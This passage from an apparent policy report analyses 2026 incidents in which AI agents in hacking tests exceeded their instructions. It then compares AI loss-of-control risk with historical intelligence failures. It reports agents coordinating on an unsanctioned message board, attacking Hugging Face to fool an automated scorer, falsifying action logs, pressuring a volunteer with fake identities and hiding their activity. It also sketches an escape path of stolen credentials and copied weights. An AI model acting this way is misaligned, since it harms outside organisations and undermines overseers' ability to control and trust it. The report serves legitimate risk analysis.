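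In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the three researchers explain why they want policymakers to use the framework anyway. Mariami Tkeshelashvili expects control to erode gradually and worries most that it will erode too slowly for anyone to notice. Ritika Verma argues that policymakers need to know what to ask and when to step in, even if they haven't mastered the technical details, and that a familiar method helps with both. Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent, defines national security as protecting a society's ability to govern itself, which makes loss of control a security matter whether or not a rival state is involved.

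This is a good reason to use the list as a plan for collecting information, but a weaker reason to use the levels as a forecast. An agency that recorded every indication in a standard form would at least begin to learn how common each one is among apparently safe systems. It could also check whether models that show an indication in tests go on to cause real incidents, without waiting for a catastrophe.

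The profession hasn't settled whether loss of control would give any warning. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write that people close to the technology can't agree on whether it "would even be visible before it mattered". Their comment appears in the foreword to the survey of security practitioners that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published in September.

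### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, which investigated with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

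Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had set by mistake. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check their method as well as their answer. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI reports that most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating, and that its version of the scorer didn't check how they got it.

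Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it examined. In the cases it saw, the falsification was meant to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a method that fools a scorer could also mislead an investigator.

METR's account is the best available outside OpenAI, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, mostly studying the period 7–13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. There was so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out deception in the model's analysis.

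### The warning that didn't reach the right people

OpenAI's timeline shows that the break-in had precursors. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal system. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the improvised message board and gaining internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 4 July heavy agent activity caused an outage, and the next day the company opened a security incident. Staff later rebuilt the affected system, incidentally erasing the board, and testing resumed. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

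About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had what warning analysts call an indication. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance. By Grabo's standard they had no warning, because the information had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

The alert that finally worked came on 19 July, when a monitoring system flagged unusual activity involving login credentials, a hard-to-hide sign of unauthorised access to resources. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days earlier, without knowing who was behind it.

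### The incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

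The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility, convinced itself otherwise and released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion, which suggests that outsiders can't be relied on to raise the alarm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger review found four cases, all in tests from the same partner.

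The British case came to light on 28 July, when the AI Security Institute's security team noticed data leaving its research systems through an anonymity network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

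The incidents don't show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's first review found it in about one run in 23,500, and the British institute found it in one in 12. The exercises, models and access differed too much for either figure to be a general rate. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, cautioned after the first two disclosures that they didn't establish an industry pattern. But companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those they contain internally. CNAS (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked on METR's investigation, as saying the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

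### Which warning level was it?

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology put the summer's incidents at Level 2, reasoning that the agents' behaviour had moved from test environments into real systems and that all the incidents involved unauthorised resource acquisition. It also found that in every case some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a route to the internet.

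The published criteria would support almost any level from 1 to 4. All the incidents began in evaluations with safeguards off, so a sceptic could call them test results and choose Level 1. The institute's own analysis supports a higher level. It found two indicators in the OpenAI case and three in the British one, and two in the same system are enough for Level 3. The behaviour had also become more sophisticated, since OpenAI's earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle. The British case had the three indicators and the concealment that Level 4 mentions, but no measurable harm.

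Verma's simpler test for separating Level 3 from Level 4 is whether people can still reverse what is happening. In each of these cases they could, so Level 4 is too high and none was a full loss of control. A scale based mainly on that question would be easier to apply than one that counts overlapping behaviours.

### Cyber incident, test failure or loss of control?

OpenAI's classification changed within weeks. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described an "unprecedented cyber incident" and stressed what the incident revealed about hacking skills. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was also an important moment for AI safety. By 26 August the company was attributing the break-in to misalignment and calling it a "warning shot". It named four behaviours: cheating for higher scores, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals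 from other agents.

Hugging Face treated the intrusion as a possible crime. It went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on the company's part. Investigators had found the source of the attack but had not identified anyone who intended it.

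Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it conceded that the line between the two isn't sharp. The Next Web likewise saw the incidents as a problem with the supply chain for AI tests rather than four separate model failures.

The British institute, a government body that tests models, declared a security incident but emphasised that no model had escaped from its secure environment. It also concluded from its own experience that harm may arise "not only when people deliberately misuse publicly available models" but also when capable agents exceed their authority inside research settings. This is the most important official statement of the summer for ranking the two risks.

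Outside commentators disagreed about the main lesson. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported experts' fears that freely available models, especially Chinese ones, could do the same within months. On that reading, the danger is that criminals will get the capability, so an incident that no human directed becomes a reason to worry about misuse. Policy Gradients' *Control Failure* argued that the hacking skills mattered less than the developers' inability to control the model. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

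Both readings are reasonable, but they lead to different responses. After a cyber incident, engineers fix the software flaws and warn other potential victims. After a test failure, they check the instructions and the network settings. If the problem is control, they also have to change how they train and supervise models. OpenAI did some of each, patching its systems, delaying training runs for its most advanced models and promising more monitoring of agents' reasoning. If it had kept its July classification, it would have had much less reason to change its training.

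### Did the agents just follow bad instructions?

The most sceptical view is that the agents did what people told them to do, and that the instructions were poor. Common Dreams described OpenAI's models as essentially doing their assignment. Anthropic makes a careful version of this argument about its own incidents. It found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal, and it points out that models in a hacking exercise are told to attack. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that in the British case nobody had explicitly told the agents what they mustn't do online.

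The argument fits Anthropic's incidents best, because the models had false information about where they were. Even in those incidents, Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised a real company, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed.

It fits the British case only partly. Some tasks were set up wrongly, so agents thought no permitted solution existed. But in other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

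The argument is weakest for OpenAI. The instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness. METR found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but very few held back. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board soon joined in. The impossible tasks help explain why the agents looked for another way, but agents that knew they were exceeding their instructions weren't simply following them.

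Better instructions would probably have prevented some of the incidents. Testers can improve theirs, but people often give vague or impossible instructions in ordinary use. When a safe system can't finish a job, it has to ask for help or give up, as an employee usually would.

Pinsent Masons also mentions a more cynical theory, that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to believe because Hugging Face reported its intrusion before OpenAI said anything, and the British institute has no models to sell.

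### How officials responded

In the United States, the first official responses came from bodies that already dealt with hacking or consumer protection. The Institute for Security and Technology reported in August that the House subcommittee on cybersecurity had asked OpenAI for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Campaign groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also mentions an industry pledge and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence".

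California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit's central allegation is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This treats the break-in much like a product-safety failure. A court can decide whether OpenAI was careless without deciding what the agents intended, a question an intelligence analyst would have to face. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and would be of little use against a system that nobody could stop.

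The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The EU's code of practice already covers loss of control, so the Commission can take up the matter without presenting it as a cybersecurity problem. Its legal position is less certain, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like these.

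The response from intelligence agencies is harder to see. The British institute's report refers readers to a joint call for action by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and to guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. As the institute describes them, both concern basic cyber defence. That advice would help against a runaway agent as well as a criminal, but it includes no estimate of how likely either is. In Washington, the Director of National Intelligence has led the Super Intelligence Force since October, but the force isn't responsible for assessing threats.

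Official attention has clearly shifted toward loss of control since July. A British minister has told Parliament that agents exceeded their operators' intentions, a state has gone to court, and two of the leading developers may face European investigations. There is much less evidence that governments now rank the two risks differently. Britain published its latest risk register a week before OpenAI's disclosure, and the US intelligence community finished its 2026 threat assessment in March. The next Annual Threat Assessment, due in early 2027, will be the first since the break-ins, and the intelligence community will have to decide whether to describe them under cyber threats, under AI or not at all.

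## How intelligence agencies handled earlier unfamiliar threats

Official inquiries, declassified documents and later scholarship show how intelligence agencies have judged unfamiliar dangers on poor evidence. The agencies underestimated or missed the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The year 2000 computer problem and the pandemic of 2020 had no adversary, so they are especially useful comparisons for loss of control.

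### Signals and noise

The terms usually used to discuss missed warnings come from *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the US government. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year, including a request for the consulate in Hawaii to report exactly where warships lay in the harbour. Wohlstetter called such clues "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around them "noise". Japanese consuls were also asking about ships in other ports, and many reports pointed to an attack in South-East Asia. She concluded that officials had plenty of relevant information, along with far too much irrelevant information.

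Collecting more intelligence therefore doesn't always help, because it adds noise as well as signals. Analysts also need some idea of what they are looking for. Someone who doesn't expect an attack on Hawaii will take a question about anchorages for routine spying. Similarly, before the July break-in, OpenAI's managers failed to see what their agents' message board meant.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

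President Richard Nixon's decision to give up US biological weapons in 1969 drew partly on an analysis from that year in which the CIA judged that Soviet commanders were sceptical about such weapons because the effects were slow and unpredictable. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, considers the CIA badly wrong, since Soviet plans for total war included biological attacks on American and NATO targets.

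That verdict may be a little harsh. By Smithson's own account, Soviet military leaders lost interest in biological weapons in the late 1960s, once they had a large nuclear arsenal. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov then persuaded them that new biotechnology made the weapons worth pursuing again, and in 1971 the leadership secretly ordered a huge expansion of the program. The CIA's view of Soviet attitudes could have been roughly right when analysts wrote it but badly out of date two years later.

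Western governments were slow to notice that the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how intelligence desks closed, experts retired and budgets fell after the treaty. The title refers to the belief that only a weapon's explosive power matters. Meanwhile, the programme grew to 40–50 facilities with about 65,000 staff. Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines.

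The best clue was an accident in April 1979, when maintenance staff at a military installation in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, failed to replace a filter and anthrax spores drifted over the city, killing at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how American analysts interpreted the event. When rumours reached an émigré newspaper in West Germany that October, the CIA found the evidence insufficient. Analysts then reviewed satellite images from the spring and spotted roadblocks and decontamination trucks.

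By March 1980 an interagency committee saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. Its reasoning is now public in the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The committee had considered other explanations, including a botched vaccine programme, and found none that fitted. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production.

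The committee was right, but the argument lasted more than a decade. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence. He doubted its second-hand sources, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible".

Meselson had another reason for caution. In the early 1980s the same agencies accused Soviet allies of attacking people in South-East Asia with a toxin known as "yellow rain", and investigators eventually found that charge unsubstantiated. Analysts had relied on circumstantial evidence in both cases and were right about one of them.

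Better access settled the matter. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and British officials pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as 15 times over the next two years, without success. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992 and let Meselson's team into Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

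The programme was even larger than American officials had alleged. The Defense Intelligence Agency said publicly in 1986 that the Soviets had gone far beyond what the treaty allowed, and Wampler and Blanton judge in retrospect that such accusations understated the problem. Scholars still disagree about parts of the programme. Smithson, drawing on the defector Ken Alibek, describes plans to deliver smallpox and plague by intercontinental missile, while Leitenberg says there is no evidence that such warheads existed.

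In *Under the Microscope*, a Stanford student thesis based on declassified documents, Zabrocka (2013) attributes the underestimate mostly to dual use. The same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and analysts could seldom tell from outside which it was making. Zabrocka also finds that the subject had low priority and that analysts were prone to mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks as they do.

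### Aum Shinrikyo before the Tokyo attack

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and injuring thousands. There had been strong warning signs. Sarin had killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto the previous June, and police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Japanese newspapers had reported traces of sarin near the group's commune and linked Aum to Matsumoto before the Tokyo attack. By March police were preparing to raid Aum's premises, but the group attacked two days before the planned date.

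American agencies seem to have made no judgement about Aum, rather than a wrong one. Congressional staff describe the group in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) as having more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000–60,000 members, more of them in Russia than in Japan. It recruited scientists, made several chemical weapons and shopped for sensitive technology in the United States. A senior American law enforcement official told the staff that "they weren't on our radar screen".

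The staff asked how a supposedly pacifist religious group could have armed itself without Western agencies noticing. The agencies probably missed it partly because they watched hostile states and political terrorists, and Aum was neither.

Attention shifted sharply afterwards, and the Spokesman-Review reported that Senator Sam Nunn called a terrorist attack the country's "top national security threat for years to come". In *Biological Weapons in the 'Shadow War'*, Cross (2021), a former deputy national intelligence officer, argues that the fear of biological terrorism went too far. Cross points out that Aum's attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum failed, and that the further attacks people expected after the anthrax letters of 2001 never came. Cross wrote before AI models could give much help with laboratory work, so the argument is better evidence about the past than about the present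 danger.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination became the most famous, but the evidence in the Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) shows that several officials had imagined such an attack and then either judged it unlikely or failed to get anyone to act.

In August 1999, the Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking by Osama bin Laden's followers. Its analysts thought it improbable because it would offer no "opportunity for dialogue" about freeing prisoners. That reasoning was sound for earlier hijackers, who usually wanted to bargain. Military planners also proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but they dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war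 in Korea.

Analysts correctly identified the general danger of terrorism but then gave it too little attention. A national estimate in 1995 predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named Wall Street, the Capitol and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. The six-page update in 1997 mentioned bin Laden in only three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda, although new information had shown that he led his own group. Agencies produced no further national estimate on terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA's counterterrorism centre set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, but its chief started work only the day before the attacks.

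The centre's head of analysis until 1999 had warned against redefining counterterrorism around "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism, because most attacks would not be of that kind. This was correct about frequency, and al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 2001. But the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning. Anyone who ranks AI risks by counting incidents could make the same mistake of underrating rare but severe events.

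The commission also found that the agencies had not applied the warning method they had developed since Pearl Harbor to attacks by aircraft. The counterterrorism centre never examined such an attack from the attackers' side, which would have shown that they needed someone able to fly a large jet. It therefore had no reason to list flight training as an indicator or to ask anyone to look for it.

In July 2001 the FBI reported suspicious flight students in Arizona. In August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school in Minnesota. The director of central intelligence received a briefing that month headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the FBI's acting director didn't learn of the arrest until 11 September. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the government's methods for warning of surprise attack had not failed but "were not really tried".

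The methods might not have worked. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles. In 2005, a presidential commission concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported.

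An article from AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers, recalls that after the 1991 Gulf War the United States discovered that Iraq's weapons programmes were advanced. Inspectors later uncovered a biological programme as well. Analysts had been fooled once, so they had good reason to assume, mistakenly, that Iraq was hiding something again.

The commission, as quoted by Drumheller and Monaghan, blamed poor collection, serious analytical errors and a failure to show how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. It found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said that the change between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggested, but did not prove, undue influence from policymakers. The commission could not fully settle this question because it had no authority to examine how policymakers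 used the intelligence.

The 2002 estimate included warnings about its own weakness. The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* quotes the agencies' admission that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's weapons programmes, and their low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use the weapons. But readers remembered the agencies' high confidence that the programmes were continuing.

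The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2009), reviewing a book by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, describes how analysts interpreted ambiguous information about dual-use sites in Iraq as threatening, although similar ambiguity had made them hesitate over the Soviet Union. Analysts seem to have relied on what they already expected of each government.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read the year 2000 as 1900. Nobody intended any harm, everyone knew when the problem would arrive, and engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward. In the United States, managers and engineers handled most of the response, rather than spies. A presidential council under John Koskinen coordinated the work, and a special Senate committee monitored progress.

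The committee struggled to get reliable information. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), its members complained about the difficulty of "sorting fact from fiction", because companies played down real faults to protect their image while internet rumours exaggerated test failures. Information about other countries was even worse.

On the night of the Y2K rollover, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty at once. Hundreds of faults followed, including late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite, but none caused serious disruption. Americans had spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, of which the federal government paid $8.5 billion. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the effort had been justified.

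Sceptics think Y2K was largely a false alarm. ERP Today's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?* recalls that critics had accused Italy of not doing enough, yet very little went wrong there. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, one would expect the countries that made fewer of them to have suffered more.

The forecasts of failures in embedded chips, the small processors inside industrial equipment, were also far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted that 2–3% would fail, or 20,000–30,000 per million. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, or 10 per million.

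Defenders of the Y2K effort can explain much of what happened abroad. The committee suggested that late starters had copied solutions from the leaders and repaired more in the last two months than anyone realised. Many organisations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby. Governments also under-reported incidents. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, told the International Y2K Cooperation Center that they had none, although reliable news services reported many. The Center (2000) described the effort as a uniquely successful experience in international cooperation.

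The Y2K repairs probably averted real harm, but part of the danger seems to have been exaggerated. Programmers fixed genuine faults in systems that handled payments and records, many of which would have failed at the same time if left alone. The fear about chips was much less justified, and earlier testing could have saved a lot of money, though how much is unknown. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* puts global spending at $300–500 billion and notes that no government, private or academic body has since studied whether it was well spent.

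The outcome alone can't show whether the decision to spend was sensible. In 1998 officials had alarming forecasts and a fixed deadline. If the forecasts had been right, a delay would have left no time for repairs.

### Pandemic warnings before 2020

US intelligence agencies warned about pandemics for years in the same annual assessments that cover terrorism and hostile states. In 2013 Director of National Intelligence James Clapper told Congress that a new and deadly respiratory pathogen could spread into a global pandemic, probably in less than six months, and that the threat was not hypothetical. The January 2019 assessment said that the United States and the world would "remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or large-scale outbreak". The warning appeared in a section on human security, after the sections on cyberattacks, weapons, terrorism and organised crime.

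Other parts of government had also prepared for outbreaks. Officials wrote a 69-page playbook in 2016, and in 2019 the health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza virus from China killing 586,000 Americans. Its draft report found confusion about which agency was in charge. In 2018, the White House had dissolved its separate directorate for global health security and moved most of the work into other offices, though officials disputed that this weakened preparedness.

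COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. In *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* (2023), the scholar Erik Dahl argued that long-range warnings were plentiful but too general to make leaders act. Democrats on the House intelligence committee concluded in 2022 that the agencies had been slow to redirect intelligence collection to the outbreak in China.

The pandemic case is evidence that intelligence agencies can assess a danger that has no adversary behind it. They described the danger correctly and repeatedly, but they couldn't make anyone responsible for preparing for it. Including it in the assessment didn't provide a budget or set a deadline.

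### How loss of control compares

| Case | Adversary | Precedent | Access to evidence | Error | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A state | Earlier programmes, including America's | Very poor until a defection in 1989 | Underestimated the scale | Little before 1989, then diplomatic pressure |
| Aum Shinrikyo | A religious sect | Matsumoto, nine months earlier | Fair in Japan, but US agencies weren't looking | US agencies made no real assessment | Police raids, after the attack |
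| 11 September | A terrorist network | Hijackings and suicide truck bombs, but not combined on this scale | Fair, but scattered among agencies | Judged the method unlikely and underestimated the scale | Missile strikes in 1998 and covert action |
| Iraq, 2002 | A state | Real weapons before 1991 | Poor, especially after inspectors left in 1998 | Saw weapons that didn't exist | Invasion |
| Year 2000 problem | None | None on this scale | Good at home, poor abroad | Overestimated chip failures and disruption abroad | Large-scale repairs before the deadline |
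| Pandemic | None | Many, including 1918 | Good on the general risk, poor on the first weeks in China | Warned correctly but too generally | Plans and exercises with little follow-through |

The evidence on loss of control most resembles the evidence on the Soviet biological weapons programme. The important facts are inside closed organisations, the same work can be harmless or dangerous, and accidents have revealed more than routine intelligence collection. But the United States did not learn about Biopreparat until a defector revealed it, whereas Congress could pass a law giving inspectors access to an AI laboratory in California.

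No agency is responsible for watching uncontrolled AI systems, just as none was responsible for watching groups like Aum. The risk also resembles the 11 September attacks, which combined elements that had been seen separately. AI agents have already broken into networks, hidden what they did and kept going when blocked, but no system has yet combined these abilities to defeat a determined effort to stop it. An analyst who calls that unlikely because no system has done it before is reasoning much as the aviation analysts did in 1999.

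The intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons is the best warning for people who want agencies to take loss of control more seriously. Evidence that a model could escape doesn't show that it will try to. An AI company that restricts access to its models for commercial reasons may also look as if it is hiding a dangerous one, just as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors looked like proof of weapons.

Of the six dangers, the year 2000 problem is closest to severe loss of control because it had neither an adversary nor a real precedent. It is also the one governments did the most about in advance. But engineers understood exactly how the fault worked and when it would occur, and the fault could not adapt to repairs. Pandemics also lack an adversary, and a virus can evolve around a vaccine somewhat as an AI system might get around a safeguard, but pandemics have centuries of precedents. Severe loss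 of control lacks an adversary, a precedent and a well-understood mechanism, and none of the six dangers lacked all three.

### Why such failures recur

In three of the cases, officials discounted a means of attack because it was new. Aviation analysts expected hijackers to bargain, few agencies expected a religious sect to make nerve gas, and Western officials who thought germ weapons impractical assumed that Moscow agreed. Officials doubted that anyone would want to carry out such an attack more than they doubted that it was technically possible. People often dismiss loss of control of AI on similar grounds, arguing that a machine would have no reason to resist its operators.

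The opposite error is to infer intent from capability. Analysts made this error about Iraq, and Cross accuses advocates of large biodefence budgets of making it too. It is hard to avoid both errors, because analysts who require proof of intent to avoid another false accusation like the one against Iraq will miss the next group like Aum.

Several warnings also reached people who had no duty to act on them. The 9/11 commissioners found that intelligence agencies passed many reports about aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration, but that nobody in government was responsible for warning about weaknesses at home. Something similar happened with the pandemic playbook. By contrast, the year 2000 problem had a council, a named official and a fixed deadline, and the repairs got done. This one case can't prove that having someone responsible made the difference, since a fixed deadline is a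 strong motive by itself.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in "Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable" (1978) that failures of this kind will keep happening. He blamed the best-known failures most often on the decision-makers who received the warnings, only occasionally on the analysts, and seldom on the people who collected the information. Evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous, so leaders fall back on what they already believe, and reforms adopted after a disaster fade as people forget it.

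Betts also thought that reforms create new problems. If an agency lowers its threshold for warning, it misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore its warnings. If it always plans for the worst case, it wastes money and may provoke a rival. If it appoints a permanent devil's advocate, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual.

The overestimate of Iraq's weapons programmes after the surprise of 1991 fits this account well. The break-ins of 2026 could provoke a similar overcorrection, in which agencies report every misbehaving AI agent as a step towards catastrophe and lose their readers' trust within a year or two.

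He advised making modest improvements and accepting what he called a "tolerance for disaster". This approach suits dangers from which a country can recover, as the United States did from Pearl Harbor. It would probably suit most bounded losses of control too, but it offers no protection against loss of control in the strict sense, which is irreversible.

### What the cases can't prove

Inquiries usually follow failures, so the record overrepresents them. Suppose agencies dismissed 100 unfamiliar dangers and five turned out to be real. Official commissions would investigate those five and find ignored signals and complacent officials in each. Someone who read only their reports would conclude that dismissing an unfamiliar danger is nearly always a mistake, although the agencies had been right 95 times out of 100.

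These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the four cases with an adversary don't show that agencies usually underestimate new threats, even though agencies underestimated the threat in three and overestimated it in one. The cases were chosen from events dramatic enough to produce an inquiry or a large literature.

Hindsight distorts the inquiries themselves. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a historical event had ended and asked how likely that ending had been. They rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told did, and were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them. The 9/11 commissioners tried to guard against this by quoting Wohlstetter's remark that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals" and asking what officials could reasonably have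 known. Even so, a report about flight students in Arizona, written two months before the attacks, looks very different to someone who knows the attacks happened.

Successful prevention is also hard to count because it later looks much like a false alarm. If governments had spent heavily on pandemic defences in 2018 and stopped COVID-19 early, many people would probably now regard the spending as a response to a false alarm, as they do the year 2000 computer repairs.

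A fairer test would need a list of the unfamiliar dangers agencies considered, how likely they thought each one was, and how each turned out. Apparently no such list is public. Agencies could start one now and include their judgements on AI, so that a later review could count correct dismissals as well as failures.

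## Methods that need neither an adversary nor a track record

Analysts, engineers and emergency planners often have to prepare for events that have never happened. Some of their methods can be used without identifying a hostile actor or collecting past cases, so they suit loss of control better than threat formulas or base rates do. The main ones are high-impact, low-probability analysis, expert forecasting, event trees, crisis exercises and planning from consequences. The evidence for them is uneven, and the methods that produce a probability aren't always the most useful to a minister.

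### High-impact, low-probability analysis

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 guide to structured techniques for intelligence analysis, includes one for events that most experts consider unlikely but that would do great harm. Analysts stop arguing about whether the event will happen and work out how it could. For loss of control, they might proceed like this:

1. Define the outcome precisely. For example, copies of a model run on outside servers for 30 days while its developer tries and fails to delete them all.
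2. Describe at least one plausible path to it. The model might find an engineer's login details during a test, rent computing power through a stolen account and copy its weights there.
3. Add triggers that could speed things up, such as a rushed release or a network connection that someone left open by mistake.
4. List signs that events had started down this path, such as unexplained cloud bills or very large outgoing transfers.
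5. Identify what could turn events aside, such as a cap on how much data can leave the building.

The resulting short paper would provide the explanation of loss of control that the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment lacked, without naming an adversary or estimating a probability.

The weakness is that a detailed story is more convincing than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break in relations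 could come about.

### Trials of structured techniques

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, concluded that US agencies greatly expanded their use of structured techniques after the intelligence failure over Iraq but did little to find out whether the techniques helped. In the study's small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used such techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. This is modest evidence in the techniques' favour, because analysts before 11 September 2001 considered too narrow a range.

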